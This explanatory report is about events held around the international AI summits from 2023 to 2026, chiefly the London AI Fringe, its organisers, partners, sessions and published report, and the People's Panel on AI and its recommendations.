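# Fringe, side and pre-summit events around the international AI summits, 2023–2026

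## What are the AI summits, and what kinds of event take place around them?

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, AI companies, researchers and civil society groups (such as charities, campaign groups, unions and professional bodies) discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Meetings in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. The host government sets the agenda, draws up the guest list and controls the texts that the summit issues. The main text is a declaration or statement for the attending countries to endorse.

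Other organisations have held their own events around these meetings. Milltown Partners, a communications firm, ran a series in London called the AI Fringe during the week of the Bletchley Park summit. In Paris, more than 100 events took place on the summit's closing day, and India invited organisations anywhere in the world to hold events in the months before the New Delhi summit. Some organisers had the host's recognition, while others never asked for it. Some also had a better chance than others of reaching the officials who wrote the summit's texts.

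### The four summits

| Summit | Host | Dates | Stated theme | Attendance | Main outcome document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | 1–2 November 2023 | Safety of the most capable AI models | About 150 people | Bletchley Declaration |
| Seoul | South Korea and United Kingdom | 21–22 May 2024 | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | 50 listed governments and organisations | Seoul Declaration |
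| Paris | France, with India as co-chair | 10–11 February 2025 | AI in the public interest | Almost 100 countries and over 1,000 other representatives (forecast) | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
| New Delhi | India | 16–20 February 2026 | People, Planet, Progress | About 600,000 people | AI Impact Summit Declaration |

The attendance figures count different things. The figure of 150 for Bletchley Park, from the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), covers the ministers, executives, academics and civil society leaders who took part in the sessions. For Seoul there is only a list of participants, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which names 20 governments, three multilateral bodies and 27 companies, universities and other organisations. The Paris figure is a forecast that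 the French president's office issued three days before the opening and that IEU Monitoring (2025) republished. The figure of 600,000 for New Delhi, from Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), cannot be a count of delegates. The summit included a public exhibition, for which the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) gave an expected attendance of more than 250,000.

Signatures are a steadier measure of growth. Leaders from 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), the version published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, lists 87 countries, the EU and one UN agency. A later issue of New India Samachar (2026) put the total at 91 countries and organisations.

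The Seoul summit was smaller than the others, and CSIS called it a "mini summit". Leaders met by video on the first day and ministers met in person on the second. According to the Australian government's page on *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, while 27 countries and the EU signed a separate ministerial statement.

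The subject matter widened too. Seoul added innovation and inclusivity to safety. In Paris, "trust in AI" was one of five themes, alongside public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025). India's programme had seven themes, including "safe and trusted AI".

### Why outside events arose

The UK government planned for only around 100 participants at Bletchley Park, to keep the discussion small and focused, according to its advance briefing, *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*. It also limited the agenda to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, along with a few specialised systems that might be as dangerous. Within that scope, it singled out two dangers: misuse, such as a model helping someone mount a biological or cyber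 attack, and loss of human control over advanced systems.

Misinformation, bias, discrimination and the automation of jobs fell outside the main agenda. The government held that existing international bodies and each country's own policy were a better place to address them. Some participants raised these harms anyway, as the Chair's Summary records. But a union worried about automated management, or a charity working on biased software, had little reason to expect an invitation. More than 100 civil society organisations and unions signed an open letter that called the summit "a missed opportunity" and complained that it excluded workers and others whom AI directly affects, Computer Weekly reported in *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*.

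The government gave people it had no room for at the summit some other ways to take part. In October 2023 it partnered on four official events with the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI), the British Academy, the Royal Society and techUK (a trade association for technology companies). Ministers and advisers also took questions from the public on social media.

Scarcity explains less about the side events in Paris and New Delhi, which had far more room. By 2025 the host itself wanted side events, and France intended them, in the words of its charter, to broaden the scope and number of discussions. The gap in the official agenda had also changed. At Bletchley Park the British government had focused on frontier AI and left bias, misinformation and job automation mainly to other forums. In Paris, as CSIS noted in *France's AI Action Summit*, some side events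 concentrated on frontier AI and loss of human control, while the leaders preferred to discuss innovation and faster progress.

### Three kinds of event

A fringe event is planned around a summit but run without the host's approval or control. A third party organises and pays for an official side event, and the host recognises it and lets it use the summit's name or logo. A pre-summit event takes place weeks or months before the summit. The host, or a third party affiliated with the host, organises it and presents it as preparation for the summit. An early event run by anyone else is still a fringe event.

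Organisers and newspapers use these labels loosely, so it is safer to ask who approved an event, who paid for it, and when it took place relative to the drafting of the summit's texts.

Approval here means that the host has decided to recognise the event itself. In Paris, a committee of the summit's organisers judged applications against the AI Action Summit's charter for side events. In India, the decision was made by IndiaAI, the government body that ran the affiliation scheme. Both could later withdraw recognition. Fringe events need no approval and the host has none to revoke, so their organisers are free to criticise the summit but have no claim on the attention of those running it. Recognition also falls short of endorsement. Under IndiaAI's *Call for Proposals* for pre-summit events, use of the logo did not imply approval of an event's content, speakers or outcomes.

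Knowing who paid for an event helps mainly to tell a third party's event from the host's own. The Paris charter left all costs to the organisers, and India did much the same, apart from small grants in exceptional cases. Some arrangements were mixed. The Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, held a workshop called *African engagement in global AI governance* in its Paris office on 11 February 2025. It was a side event of the summit and had "support" from the French foreign ministry, which may mean money or help with invitations. The UK government wrote that it was "partnering" on its four October events, which leaves it unclear who paid for them. In New Delhi, outside organisations also ran sessions inside the summit venue, under a separate *Call for Proposals* from IndiaAI. IndiaAI provided the hall and the organisations met the other costs. These sessions were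 official side events because third parties organised them and were responsible for their content.

The timing of these events matters because governments settle most of a declaration before the delegates arrive. A draft of the Bletchley declaration was dated 16 October 2023, and officials aimed to agree the final wording by 25 October, according to a Bloomberg report that Fortune (2023) and The Edge Singapore carried. The Alan Turing Institute and the British Academy held their events on 11 and 12 October, before the date on that draft. The techUK event was on 17 October and the Royal Society's was on 25 October. The AI Fringe opened on 30 October, five days after the target date for the final wording.

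The gap was even clearer in Paris, where EU governments had all approved the statement for endorsement by the evening of 6 February 2025 (Council of the EU, *End of Written Procedure*, 2025), five days before the charter's side events on 11 February. The Council circulated the text as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) on 7 February, three days before the summit opened. This version had "XX" in place of the number of countries and used the past tense for a discussion of AI and energy that the summit had not yet held.

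India's pre-summit events had a better chance of influencing the summit declaration. Organisers could hold them from 11 August 2025 to 31 January 2026. *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026), an entry in the Austrian Parliament's register, shows that as late as 15 January the European Commission was only giving notice that it intended to enter discussions on a declaration. The text was settled quickly after that. The revised draft that the Council of the EU distributed on 10 February, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), matches the final version except for spelling and grammar corrections and the added names of the endorsers.

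Unlike a declaration, a chair's summary is the host's own account of the discussions. The British one came out on the summit's last day, so it might still have reflected an event held too late to influence the declaration. An event that is too late for one summit can also be in time to influence the next. The AI Fringe could hardly have altered the Bletchley Declaration, but it took place more than six months before the Seoul summit.

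### When a minister opens a private event

A trade association might hire a hall in the capital during summit week, sell sponsorship to technology companies and persuade the host country's technology minister to give the opening speech. The event would look official to anyone in the audience.

The association's gathering is still a fringe event, even with a minister speaking, unless the host has recognised it. The minister accepted an invitation, but no one in government approved the programme or the speakers, or let the association use the summit's name, and sponsors paid for the event. The summit declaration was probably complete by then, so the minister could more easily convey the government's message to the audience than the audience could influence the text. If the association had applied for and received recognition, the same gathering would be an official side event, even if the minister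 cancelled. If it had met four months earlier with the host's affiliation, it would be a pre-summit event.

The opposite error is possible with the AI Global Forum in Seoul. According to CSIS, the South Korean foreign ministry organised the forum, in the same location as the summit and with mostly the same participants. Ministers who spoke there were therefore among the hosts. The Korea Times, in *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024), called it a side event of the summit and reported that the prime minister, Han Duck-soo, gave an opening address. The foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, in his *Opening Remarks* (2024), described it as running in parallel with the summit. Either phrase could suggest an outside organiser.

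### What counts as evidence of influence

An event can take place early enough to influence a summit and still have no effect on it. Attendance by officials is the weakest evidence of influence, because it shows only that influence was possible. An official in the audience may report back to the people drafting the declaration, or may have come to meet someone, and a minister who opens an event may leave before the discussion starts.

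A submitted report is somewhat better, because it gives the summit's organisers the event's conclusions in writing. It needs an input route, meaning a defined way for results to reach the people who draft the agenda or the texts. The French and Indian schemes both required reports from event organisers, and hosts have made large promises about such routes. The UK government wrote that the outcomes of its four October events would "feed directly into the Summit planning", and IndiaAI told prospective organisers that they could help to shape the summit's deliberations and outcomes. Both promises were made before the events, so they show only what the hosts intended, and a receipt for a report shows only that someone sent it.

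Citation in an official text is stronger, because the host has then publicly acknowledged the event. The Bletchley Park Chair's Summary credits conversations hosted by the Royal Society, techUK, the British Academy and the Alan Turing Institute with helping to make substantive discussion possible, but it does not attribute any particular conclusion to any of the four.

The strongest evidence is that a text changed because of an event. To show this, one would want a draft from before the event, a recommendation made there, a later draft that adopts it, and some reason to think the change did not come from a government or company asking for the same thing. A drafter's own account could provide that reason, but similar wording alone could not. Both the French and the Indian schemes required applicants to show a connection with the summit's themes, so an event's report and the declaration would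 probably resemble each other even if no official had read the report.

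## Who organised and paid for the AI Fringe, and what happened there?

The AI Fringe was a series of talks, interviews and panel discussions that ran from 30 October to 3 November 2023, the same week as the Bletchley Park summit on 1 and 2 November. Its main venue was the British Library in London, and there were other events around the country. Milltown Partners, whose clients include technology companies, organised the Fringe. The Fringe listed 24 partners, including Google DeepMind, Barclays, the Alan Turing Institute, several charities and Milltown itself.

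The British government did not run the Fringe. *AI Fringe*, Lucy Smith's (2023) article for the news site AIhub, described the series as completely independent of the summit. But Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, spoke there on the first morning, and four national regulators sent senior staff to a panel.

### The organiser and its aims

In *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, a report that the AI Fringe published in early 2024, the organisers said they had conceived the Fringe as a complement to the summit, which concentrated on frontier AI, and had brought in partners from civil society, universities and industry from the outset. Civil society groups who contributed to the report said the Fringe arose partly because the public and civil society needed more of a voice in the discussion that the summit had started.

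The Fringe's stated goals were to collect opinions from companies, campaigners and researchers on how to make AI safe and useful; to offer a platform to all communities, including historically underrepresented ones; and to improve understanding of AI "so organisations can harness its benefits". None of these goals involved changing the summit's agenda or declaration. The third also suited the partner companies that sell AI systems or advice about them.

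Gina Neff, executive director of the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at the University of Cambridge, attended the Fringe, spoke on a panel and kept a public diary of the week. In *AI Safety Summit Diary*, Neff (2023) identified Milltown as the company that organised the Fringe and described Aidan Peppin of Milltown as one of the forces behind it. The diary is a friendly account, and Neff also led the strategy group of Responsible AI UK, a national research programme that was one of the Fringe's partners.

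Paddy Harverson and D-J Collins founded Milltown Partners in 2013. Harverson had been communications secretary to the royal family and Collins had been Google's head of global communications and policy in London, according to *Paddy Harverson*, a Spear's profile in a guide to advisers for wealthy people. Milltown says on its website that its clients are technology companies, global investors, well-known brands, sports franchises and influential individuals. Its services include guidance through policy and regulatory debates "to protect and grow businesses".

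By 2025 Milltown had more than 150 staff in London, Brussels, Dublin, San Francisco and New York, and its employees owned it through a trust, according to BestinBrussels' *Leading Boutiques, Specialists and Start-ups 2025/26* (2025), a directory of public affairs firms. The directory also mentions policy staff who had come from governments, European institutions, Google, Facebook, Uber and Airbnb. It describes part of the Brussels team's work as "policy influencing", which means putting clients in touch with the right people at the right point in the policymaking process.

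Running the Fringe was close to Milltown's usual work. The firm makes its money by knowing policymakers and helping companies talk to them, so it had a commercial interest in spending a week putting ministers, regulators, academics and technology executives on the same stage, whether or not anyone paid it a fee. That interest does not show that Milltown arranged the programme to suit its clients.

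### The 24 partners

The list of partners in *Perspectives from the AI Fringe* does not sort them by type or explain what each one did. They fall roughly into these groups:

| Type | Partners | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | Faculty, Google DeepMind, Workday | 3 |
| Other businesses | Accenture, Barclays (Eagle Labs), Bureau Bureau, Clifford Chance, Ginkgo Bioworks, Milltown Partners, Phoenix Court | 7 |
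| Research bodies and academies | Ada Lovelace Institute, Alan Turing Institute, British Academy, Institute for the Future of Work, Responsible AI UK, Royal Academy of Engineering | 6 |
| Charities and other non-profit groups | Center for Democracy and Technology, Colorintech, Mozilla, Open Data Institute, Partnership on AI | 5 |
| Trade associations | Startup Coalition, techUK | 2 |
| Standards body | British Standards Institution (BSI) | 1 |

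Some of these classifications are debatable. Accenture is a technology consultancy and Ginkgo Bioworks is a biotechnology company, so a looser definition would put five technology companies on the list. Several of the research bodies are also registered charities. But on any reasonable count, companies and their trade associations made up about half the partners, and research bodies and non-profit groups made up most of the rest. That matches the mix of industry, academia and civil society that the organisers said they wanted.

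Google DeepMind was the only partner building frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft were not partners. No trade union was a partner either, although unions had signed the open letter complaining that the summit shut out workers. The closest partner to a union was the Institute for the Future of Work, a research organisation concerned with employment. All five partners that were charities or non-profit groups were British or American.

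The list also omits some organisations that contributed. Connected by Data, a campaign group for public involvement in decisions about data, helped to edit *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, and Promising Trouble, a social enterprise, contributed to the civil society section, but neither is among the 24. Other outside organisations planned their own sessions. AI Standards Hub's *Standards for responsible AI (AI Fringe)* (2023) records that the Hub, which promotes technical standards for AI, curated a panel on 31 October. The speakers included Tim McGarr of BSI, a partner.

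The Fringe gave universities a chance to show their research to visitors. Academics from across King's College London took part in several events, according to the university's *AI Fringe hosts King's artificial intelligence experts* (2023). Sana Khareghani, a professor at King's and policy lead at Responsible AI UK, had previously run the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence. Khareghani hoped the week would bring British research on responsible AI to the world's attention and lead to collaborations abroad.

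### Who paid

Faculty, a British company that builds AI systems for businesses and public bodies, called itself a "proud sponsor of the AI Fringe event series" in an invitation to a party on 2 November (Faculty, 2023). It did not give the amount in the invitation or explain what the sponsorship paid for.

Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, spoke on a panel on the opening day, and the company later edited the industry section of *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*. Shaheen Sayed, chief executive for the UK, Ireland and Africa at Accenture, which was a partner, was on the same panel. Faculty was a well-known British AI company with a long-standing interest in safety, so it might have been given both roles even if it had not paid. It is impossible to tell whether its money influenced either role without the terms of the sponsorship.

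It is unclear whether the other partners paid. *Perspectives from the AI Fringe* contains no budget or accounts, and it does not separate partners who gave money from those who gave time, speakers or publicity. Five days in a central London venue, with recording, must have cost a fair amount. Milltown could have paid for it alone, charged some of the partners, or shared the cost with them.

Contributions in kind are easier to find. The AI Standards Hub put together its panel. Responsible AI UK supplied speakers, ran discussions with academics and helped to edit the report. What Neff called the afterparty was held at Google DeepMind's headquarters after the second day's sessions. Some organisations contributed whole events. Digital Science, which makes software for researchers, held an evening of talks on AI in research as part of the Fringe's programme, according to its *FuturePub London*.

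These contributions took up a much larger share of a small organisation's resources than of a large one's. In *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, the civil society groups praised the work that the Fringe had highlighted, but wrote that much of it was "resourced through good will without proper support for civil-society organisations". A technology company can send a member of its policy team for the day as part of the job, while a small charity may have to take someone off other work.

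Milltown's client list for autumn 2023 would show whether any of the partners were also paying the firm for other work. The register of lobbying clients from PRCA (2025), a trade association for public relations firms, covers September to 1 December 2023. In it, iNHouse Communications declared Google as a client, and Inline Policy declared Stability AI, the developer of an image generator. Milltown has no entry in its alphabetical place, between MHP Group and Morrison Media. It may still have had technology clients at the time, because a firm can work for them without appearing in a trade association's register.

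Milltown's entry in the BestinBrussels directory for 2025/26 lists Dropbox, Intuit, Indeed, Trustpilot and Nextdoor as key clients. All are online or software companies, and none was a Fringe partner. *Milltown Partners Group Limited (Milltown Partners)*, an entry in the Irish government's lobbying register, Lobbying.ie, shows that the firm arranged meetings between Intuit, which makes accounting software, and Irish officials about the use of AI by small and medium-sized businesses. This later evidence shows that Milltown had technology clients with an interest in AI policy, but it does not identify the firm's clients during the week of the Fringe.

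### Five days at the British Library

Each day had its own theme. Monday's was "AI for everyone" and Tuesday's was what AI safety means in practice. On Wednesday, as the delegates gathered at Bletchley Park, the Fringe sessions covered biology, people, culture and climate. Thursday's sessions were about work, safety, law and democracy, and Friday's were about what should come next.

In *Secretary of State speech to AI fringe*, Michelle Donelan thanked Milltown and mentioned events in Oxford, Cambridge, Bristol and Edinburgh as well as London. Much of the speech promoted British AI, including hospital software from Brainomix, self-driving cars from Wayve and protein research at Google DeepMind. Donelan also publicised a £100 million programme to apply AI to conditions such as dementia. She then discussed the risks of frontier AI, which the government had set out in reports the week before,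 and said the greatest risk of all was to do nothing. She also discussed the AI Safety Institute that the government planned to create to test new models.

Donelan's speech also made the summit's agenda sound wider than it was. She said the meeting at Bletchley Park would help governments deal with misinformation, deepfakes and the danger that AI would worsen global inequality, although the government's briefing had left misinformation mainly to other forums. She may have been trying to be tactful towards an audience that cared about those subjects. She called events like the Fringe "absolutely crucial" for making the voices of wider society heard, but did not explain how those voices would reach the summit.

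Critics featured more in the rest of Monday's programme. John Thornhill, innovation editor of the Financial Times, joined Warner, Sayed and the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz for a session on navigating the hype around AI. In the afternoon the Labour MP Harriet Harman joined a panel on how to stop AI from perpetuating privilege and widening social gaps. The other panellists were Adrian Joseph, a board member of the insurer Direct Line Group, and Linda Bonyo, founder of the Lawyers Hub. Bonyo described what she went through to get into Britain to speak, and asked about the 10,000 other African lawyers who could not get a visa. Neff thought the session "brilliant and important", and came away thinking about what such debates lose when they exclude people.

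Regional inequality within Britain came up the same afternoon. Responsible AI UK had been consulting people around the country, and its researchers discussed the findings in a session hosted by the technology entrepreneur Martha Lane Fox. They saw a risk that debates about responsible AI would ignore regional economic concerns. Lane Fox cited meetings in Doncaster, a former mining town in northern England, to show how unevenly prepared the country was.

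Speakers on Tuesday's standards panel discussed how technical standards could support responsible AI, including the safety of frontier models, and why countries and interest groups needed to cooperate in writing them. Later that day the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt talked with the Conservative MP Chloe Smith about how AI safety could help people to benefit from the technology. Shadbolt dismissed the idea that frontier models were conscious. Neff recorded him as saying, "There is nothing at home in the circuits." He was more concerned that AI would spread through many public services at once, and he wanted schools to teach children a new kind of digital civics.

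Another panel that week discussed what "AI safety" should mean. The speakers considered what AI could learn from industries that already have safety rules, and how such rules win public trust by managing a wide range of risks, not only the most extreme ones. The government, by contrast, had defined the summit's subject mainly as extreme risks.

The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *AI Fringe Day 4* (2023) lists sessions on AI and the future of work, law and bias, safety cultures, and information and democracy. They took place on Thursday, the second day of the Bletchley Park summit, which had left several of these subjects aside.

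The panel on work brought together Neff, Anne-Marie Imafidon of the education charity Stemettes, Abigail Gilbert of the Institute for the Future of Work, Wilson Wong of the personnel managers' professional body CIPD, and Rebecca Thomas of the Equality and Human Rights Commission. They discussed how AI would change the skills people needed over the next decade, and how widely skills and readiness varied between regions. Wong said that people and companies were asking themselves, "Is all of this up to me?" Neff summarised the panel's worry that, without meaningful regulation, the risks of frontier models would fall on ordinary people and firms. The summit's own agenda did not connect its subject to the workplace in this way.

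Thursday also had a session on open-source AI, meaning models that developers release for others to use and modify. Peter Cihon of the software platform GitHub and Amanda Brock of the industry body OpenUK discussed whether open release speeds up research, what risks it brings, and who should be liable if something goes wrong.

The four regulators' panel dealt with who would enforce the rules, a more immediate question for British companies. The speakers were Will Hayter of the Competition and Markets Authority, Yih-Choung Teh of the communications regulator Ofcom, Jessica Rusu of the Financial Conduct Authority and Stephen Almond of the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection. Kate Jones introduced the session. She was chief executive of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which the four bodies coordinate their work. According to DRCF (2023),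 the speakers discussed their joint work on AI and a planned AI and Digital Hub. These officials had a direct say in how British law would apply to AI products, so a company lawyer or campaigner in the audience could learn something useful from them whatever happened at the summit.

### Who could attend

The organisers wanted the discussions to be open to the public, and at least some sessions were free. OpenUK's *Striking the balance* (2023) lists the conversation about open source as free, with a request to register. Neff met students from the London School of Economics and the Oxford Internet Institute, consultants, academics and people who work on technical standards at the Fringe. Swedish and Canadian television journalists interviewed Neff on the second day.

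Neither Smith's article nor *Perspectives from the AI Fringe* gives a count of visitors or viewers. The wide range of people Neff met can't substitute for a count, because Neff moved among people in AI policy and was likely to meet more of them. The clearest exception to that professional crowd was the People's Panel on AI, 11 members of the public who attended selected sessions and drew up recommendations.

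Tickets were free, but some people still faced obstacles to attending. Thursday's programme ran from 8:30am to 4:30pm, so most people in ordinary jobs would have had to take the day off. Someone from Doncaster would also have had to pay for the train, and Bonyo's remark about visas applied to almost anyone from a country whose citizens need one. The recordings helped with all of this, because people could watch the talks, interviews and panels online afterwards, but online viewers could not put a question to a regulator or talk to a speaker in the corridor.

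Some of the best chances to talk came in the evenings, outside the public programme. Donelan spoke again at the party at Google DeepMind's headquarters on the Tuesday, this time alongside James Manyika, a senior Google executive. Neff talked there with the social scientists Genevieve Bell and Alondra Nelson, who were about to go to Bletchley Park. Two nights later, Dorothy Chou, Google DeepMind's head of policy, and a partner at the investment firm Radical Ventures invited a small group to dinner. The guests had attended the summit or the Fringe and wanted to discuss what should follow.

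Faculty held its party that same Thursday on the tenth floor of the Standard hotel, and the invitation offered cocktails and "top-tier networking". Dinners and parties are normal at conferences in every field, but a member of the public who could watch Donelan speak on Monday had much less chance of talking to her on Tuesday night.

### *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*

The organisers intended the report for policymakers to use. The editorial team came from the Ada Lovelace Institute, Connected by Data, Faculty, Milltown and Responsible AI UK. They summarised what people in academia, civil society and industry broadly agreed on in separate sections for each group, and did not try to write a joint position. All three groups addressed regulation, skills and the adoption of AI. A further section contains the recommendations of the People's Panel.

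The sections drew on different sources. Responsible AI UK worked with the Alan Turing Institute on the academic section, using contributions to the Fringe, roundtables, interviews and written comments. That section names some of the people whose ideas it reports, including the law professor Marion Oswald, who argued that police officers must understand the statistics behind an AI tool before they act on its output. The Ada Lovelace Institute edited the civil society section from the views of six named organisations, including itself. Faculty edited the industry section from discussions among industry partners and speakers' remarks at the Fringe, but the section does not name the companies whose views it summarises.

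That makes the industry section the hardest to assess. A reader cannot tell whether it reflects the views of banks and law firms that use AI, companies that sell it, or mostly Faculty. The organisers warned that no section represented the views of any single organisation, so the industry section cannot show what Barclays, for example, thought about AI regulation.

Civil society and industry agreed that regulators needed more money and stronger powers. The civil society groups wanted a "properly funded and empowered regulatory ecosystem". The industry contributors wrote that the government's plan to rely on existing regulators would succeed only if those regulators had the resources, skills and authority to make and enforce rules. They wanted clear rules because having to guess at what was acceptable would discourage companies from investing and undermine trust between businesses.

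They disagreed about what kind of law should give regulators those powers. The civil society groups called for comprehensive new legislation that would let regulators obtain information about AI systems, enforce their decisions and place legal duties on developers and users. They argued that voluntary codes like those suggested at the summit would not make companies put safety first. The industry contributors preferred to build on the government's AI white paper, under which each existing regulator would handle AI in its own field. They accepted that some uses of AI span several fields and would need special treatment, but warned against accidentally stifling innovation. The academics favoured specific laws for specific settings, such as policing, with a clear body to oversee them.

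Another difference concerned data. The industry contributors wanted the government to turn the holdings of the National Health Service, the BBC and the companies register into high-quality training data for companies and universities, with safeguards for privacy and copyright. The civil society groups also supported public datasets, provided they were managed responsibly. But they objected to a data protection bill then before Parliament, which they thought would loosen controls on companies' use of data for AI research and make AI less transparent.

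The charities went further than the companies on work, asking for a new law on AI and employment and a duty to consult workers and their representatives. The industry contributors wrote about visas for skilled staff, retraining and public understanding of AI. They suggested that if people knew enough to make informed choices, the government could rely less on uniform regulation. That would suit companies, but employees who have no say over which software their managers use would struggle to make such choices.

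Both groups also thought the debate paid too little attention to the ordinary effects of AI. The civil society groups wanted the new AI Safety Institute to study all kinds of AI in actual use, in hospitals or on social media, instead of testing only advanced models in the laboratory. The industry contributors wrote that existential risks were important but beyond the public's influence, and that the government should prioritise people's present concerns. But the civil society groups wanted to prevent harm to people the summit had overlooked, while the industry contributors wanted the public to be less afraid of buying and using AI.

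The report came out as the government was publishing its response to the white paper consultation. In the foreword, the organisers wrote that it was encouraging to see some of the issues from the Fringe in that response, including bias, privacy and skills, but they did not claim that the Fringe was the reason. Charities, companies and academics had been raising the same issues with the government for years, so the overlap alone is little evidence that the Fringe influenced the response.

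### Seoul and after

The second AI Fringe, held on 5 June 2024, two weeks after the Seoul summit, was much smaller and lasted half a day. According to *AI Fringe 2024* (Smith, 2024), it consisted mainly of two panels, one on progress in AI safety over the previous year and one on the challenges of making AI responsible and trustworthy. A closing address looked ahead to the summit in France. The organisers again published recordings.

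*Developing and Deploying AI* (Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, 2024) reports that the event returned to the British Library, with speakers from Britain, South Korea and France. They discussed the priorities and results of the Seoul summit and what had changed since Bletchley Park. Neff, who spoke on the second panel, called for more citizens and civil society groups to be included. Their limited involvement had been one of the Fringe's founding complaints seven months earlier.

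In 2023 the Fringe ran before, during and after the summit. In 2024 it began after the Seoul declaration had been published, so speakers could assess the text and suggest priorities for Paris. Unlike the AI Global Forum in Seoul, the London meeting was independent of both host governments.

Milltown Partners was still using the AI Fringe name in 2026, when it joined techUK for an evening event in London about the New Delhi summit. Its invitation, *AI Fringe x techUK*, advertised a panel discussion and a drinks reception. People from civil society, industry, universities and the British government who had been in India were to report on what had happened and on what Britain should do next.

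The intended audience in 2026 seems narrower than in 2023. The Fringe's slogan in 2023 was "AI for everyone", and its organisers set out to reach communities that had little voice in the debate. The 2026 invitation offered guests a chance to "connect with fellow leaders shaping the future of AI policy and practice". Registration alone does not make the 2026 event exclusive, since the free session on open source in 2023 also required it.

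## What did citizens and campaign groups organise for themselves in London?

The 11 members of the People's Panel on AI spent four days in London attending Fringe sessions, questioning experts, trying out AI tools and discussing what they had heard. On the Friday afternoon they presented seven recommendations. The panel was an experiment to see whether people with no special knowledge of AI could follow a policy debate as it happened and contribute to it by the end of the week.

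Campaign groups and others also held events around the summit, outside the Fringe programme. Some organisers objected to the government's choice of guests and topics, while others wanted the summit to stay focused on extreme risks.

### Who set up the People's Panel

Three organisations, rather than citizens themselves, organised the panel. Connected by Data, the campaign group that later helped edit the Fringe's report, designed it. Hopkins Van Mil, a social research company, ran the discussions. The Sortition Foundation, a not-for-profit that recruits participants by lottery, chose the members.

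The Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public helped to pay for the panel, as did the Mozilla Foundation and the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery, according to Connected by Data. Its *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) calls Mozilla the "anchor funder". The Ada Lovelace Institute paid for an independent evaluation. Staff from the institute, the Kavli Centre and Milltown Partners sat on an advisory group. Milltown ran the Fringe, so it was advising a project that would judge its own event, although the panel did criticise the Fringe.

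The team had six weeks from design to delivery. Henrietta Hopkins, the lead facilitator, had worried that this was too little time to apply the method properly, but she later said that the team had kept to the principles of deliberation.

### How the lottery worked

Panels like this resemble juries. The best-known version is the citizens' assembly, which Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* defines as a group of the public randomly sampled to reflect the wider population, which explores an issue and recommends policies. Organisers invite many people and ask those who are interested for some personal details. They then hold a stratified lottery, drawing names at random within set groups, such as age bands or regions, so that the final panel roughly matches the population. The members learn about the subject, question experts and discuss it with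 a facilitator before they recommend anything. A poll, by contrast, records what people think without giving them time to find out more.

To recruit the People's Panel on AI, the Sortition Foundation wrote to people who had already opted in to its list of possible participants, according to *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* by Tim Davies (2023), research director of Connected by Data. More than 490 expressed an interest, and the foundation drew 12. Half were women and half were men, they were aged 22 to 70, and their ethnic backgrounds broadly matched the UK population. The foundation also balanced the panel by experience of AI, from people who could confidently explain it to complete newcomers. *Let's give people power over AI*, an essay by Tennison and Davies for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, says the selection also took account of region, rural or urban location and local deprivation.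 The panel included retired engineers, carers, civil servants and a tearoom owner.

All the members lived in England, although the Kavli Centre (KCESP) later wrote that they came from across the UK. Twelve people met on Zoom on 25 October for a two-hour introduction, and eleven took part in the week in London.

### Four days of listening and arguing

The panel started work in London on Tuesday 31 October. At the Kavli Centre's Hopes and Fears Lab session, members talked to scientists about AI in health, work and creative jobs, and about AI and truth. A timer limited each conversation to 15 minutes, but some visitors turned it over to keep talking. Members also tried out AI tools and learned, for example, that ChatGPT at the time could not give the day's weather because its training data stopped at an earlier date.

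On Thursday, for example, the panel began at the British Library with Fringe sessions on the future of work, then moved to the Digital Catapult, a nearby innovation centre, to deliberate and to watch a recording of the Bletchley Park summit's closing session from the evening before. Back at the library, the members privately discussed who should do what in governing AI with four experts: Katie Arthur from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), Martin Tisné of the philanthropic organisation Luminate, Jack Stilgoe of Responsible AI UK and Abigail Gilbert of the Institute for the Future of Work. After a last Fringe panel, on democratic institutions, the members wrote a "postcard from the future" describing a world in 2028 where AI had gone well, with better cancer research, personal tuition, more affordable housing and less time in front of screens.

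On Friday morning the panel wrote its recommendations and reviewed the week. Members were glad to have heard about jobs, education, elections and the creative industries, and to have learned that not everyone thinks AI is a good idea. They wanted more on climate change, the power of technologists, the present harms of social media and the ways citizens could take part in decisions. They also wanted practical safety systems to deal with AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction. The panel was therefore asking for more on both present harms and extreme risks, which many campaigners that week treated as competing for attention.

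### The seven recommendations

The panel presented its conclusions at 1:30pm to an audience that included people from techUK, Mozilla, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Google. As Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, set them out, the members asked for:

1. A global governing body for AI, made up of citizens, impartial experts and governments, with poorer countries included in regulatory cooperation.
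2. A British system of AI governance with citizens at its centre. Roundtables of researchers, companies and civil society would supply evidence, and citizens and the government would work with them on decisions.
3. Efforts to raise awareness of AI in schools, homes, workplaces and communities, covering risks such as social media addiction as well as the opportunities.
4. Training to help people move safely into work alongside AI, perhaps paid for by a tax on employers.
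5. A continuing national conversation about AI, in which the People's Panel would carry on.
6. Inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI serves and balances human needs.
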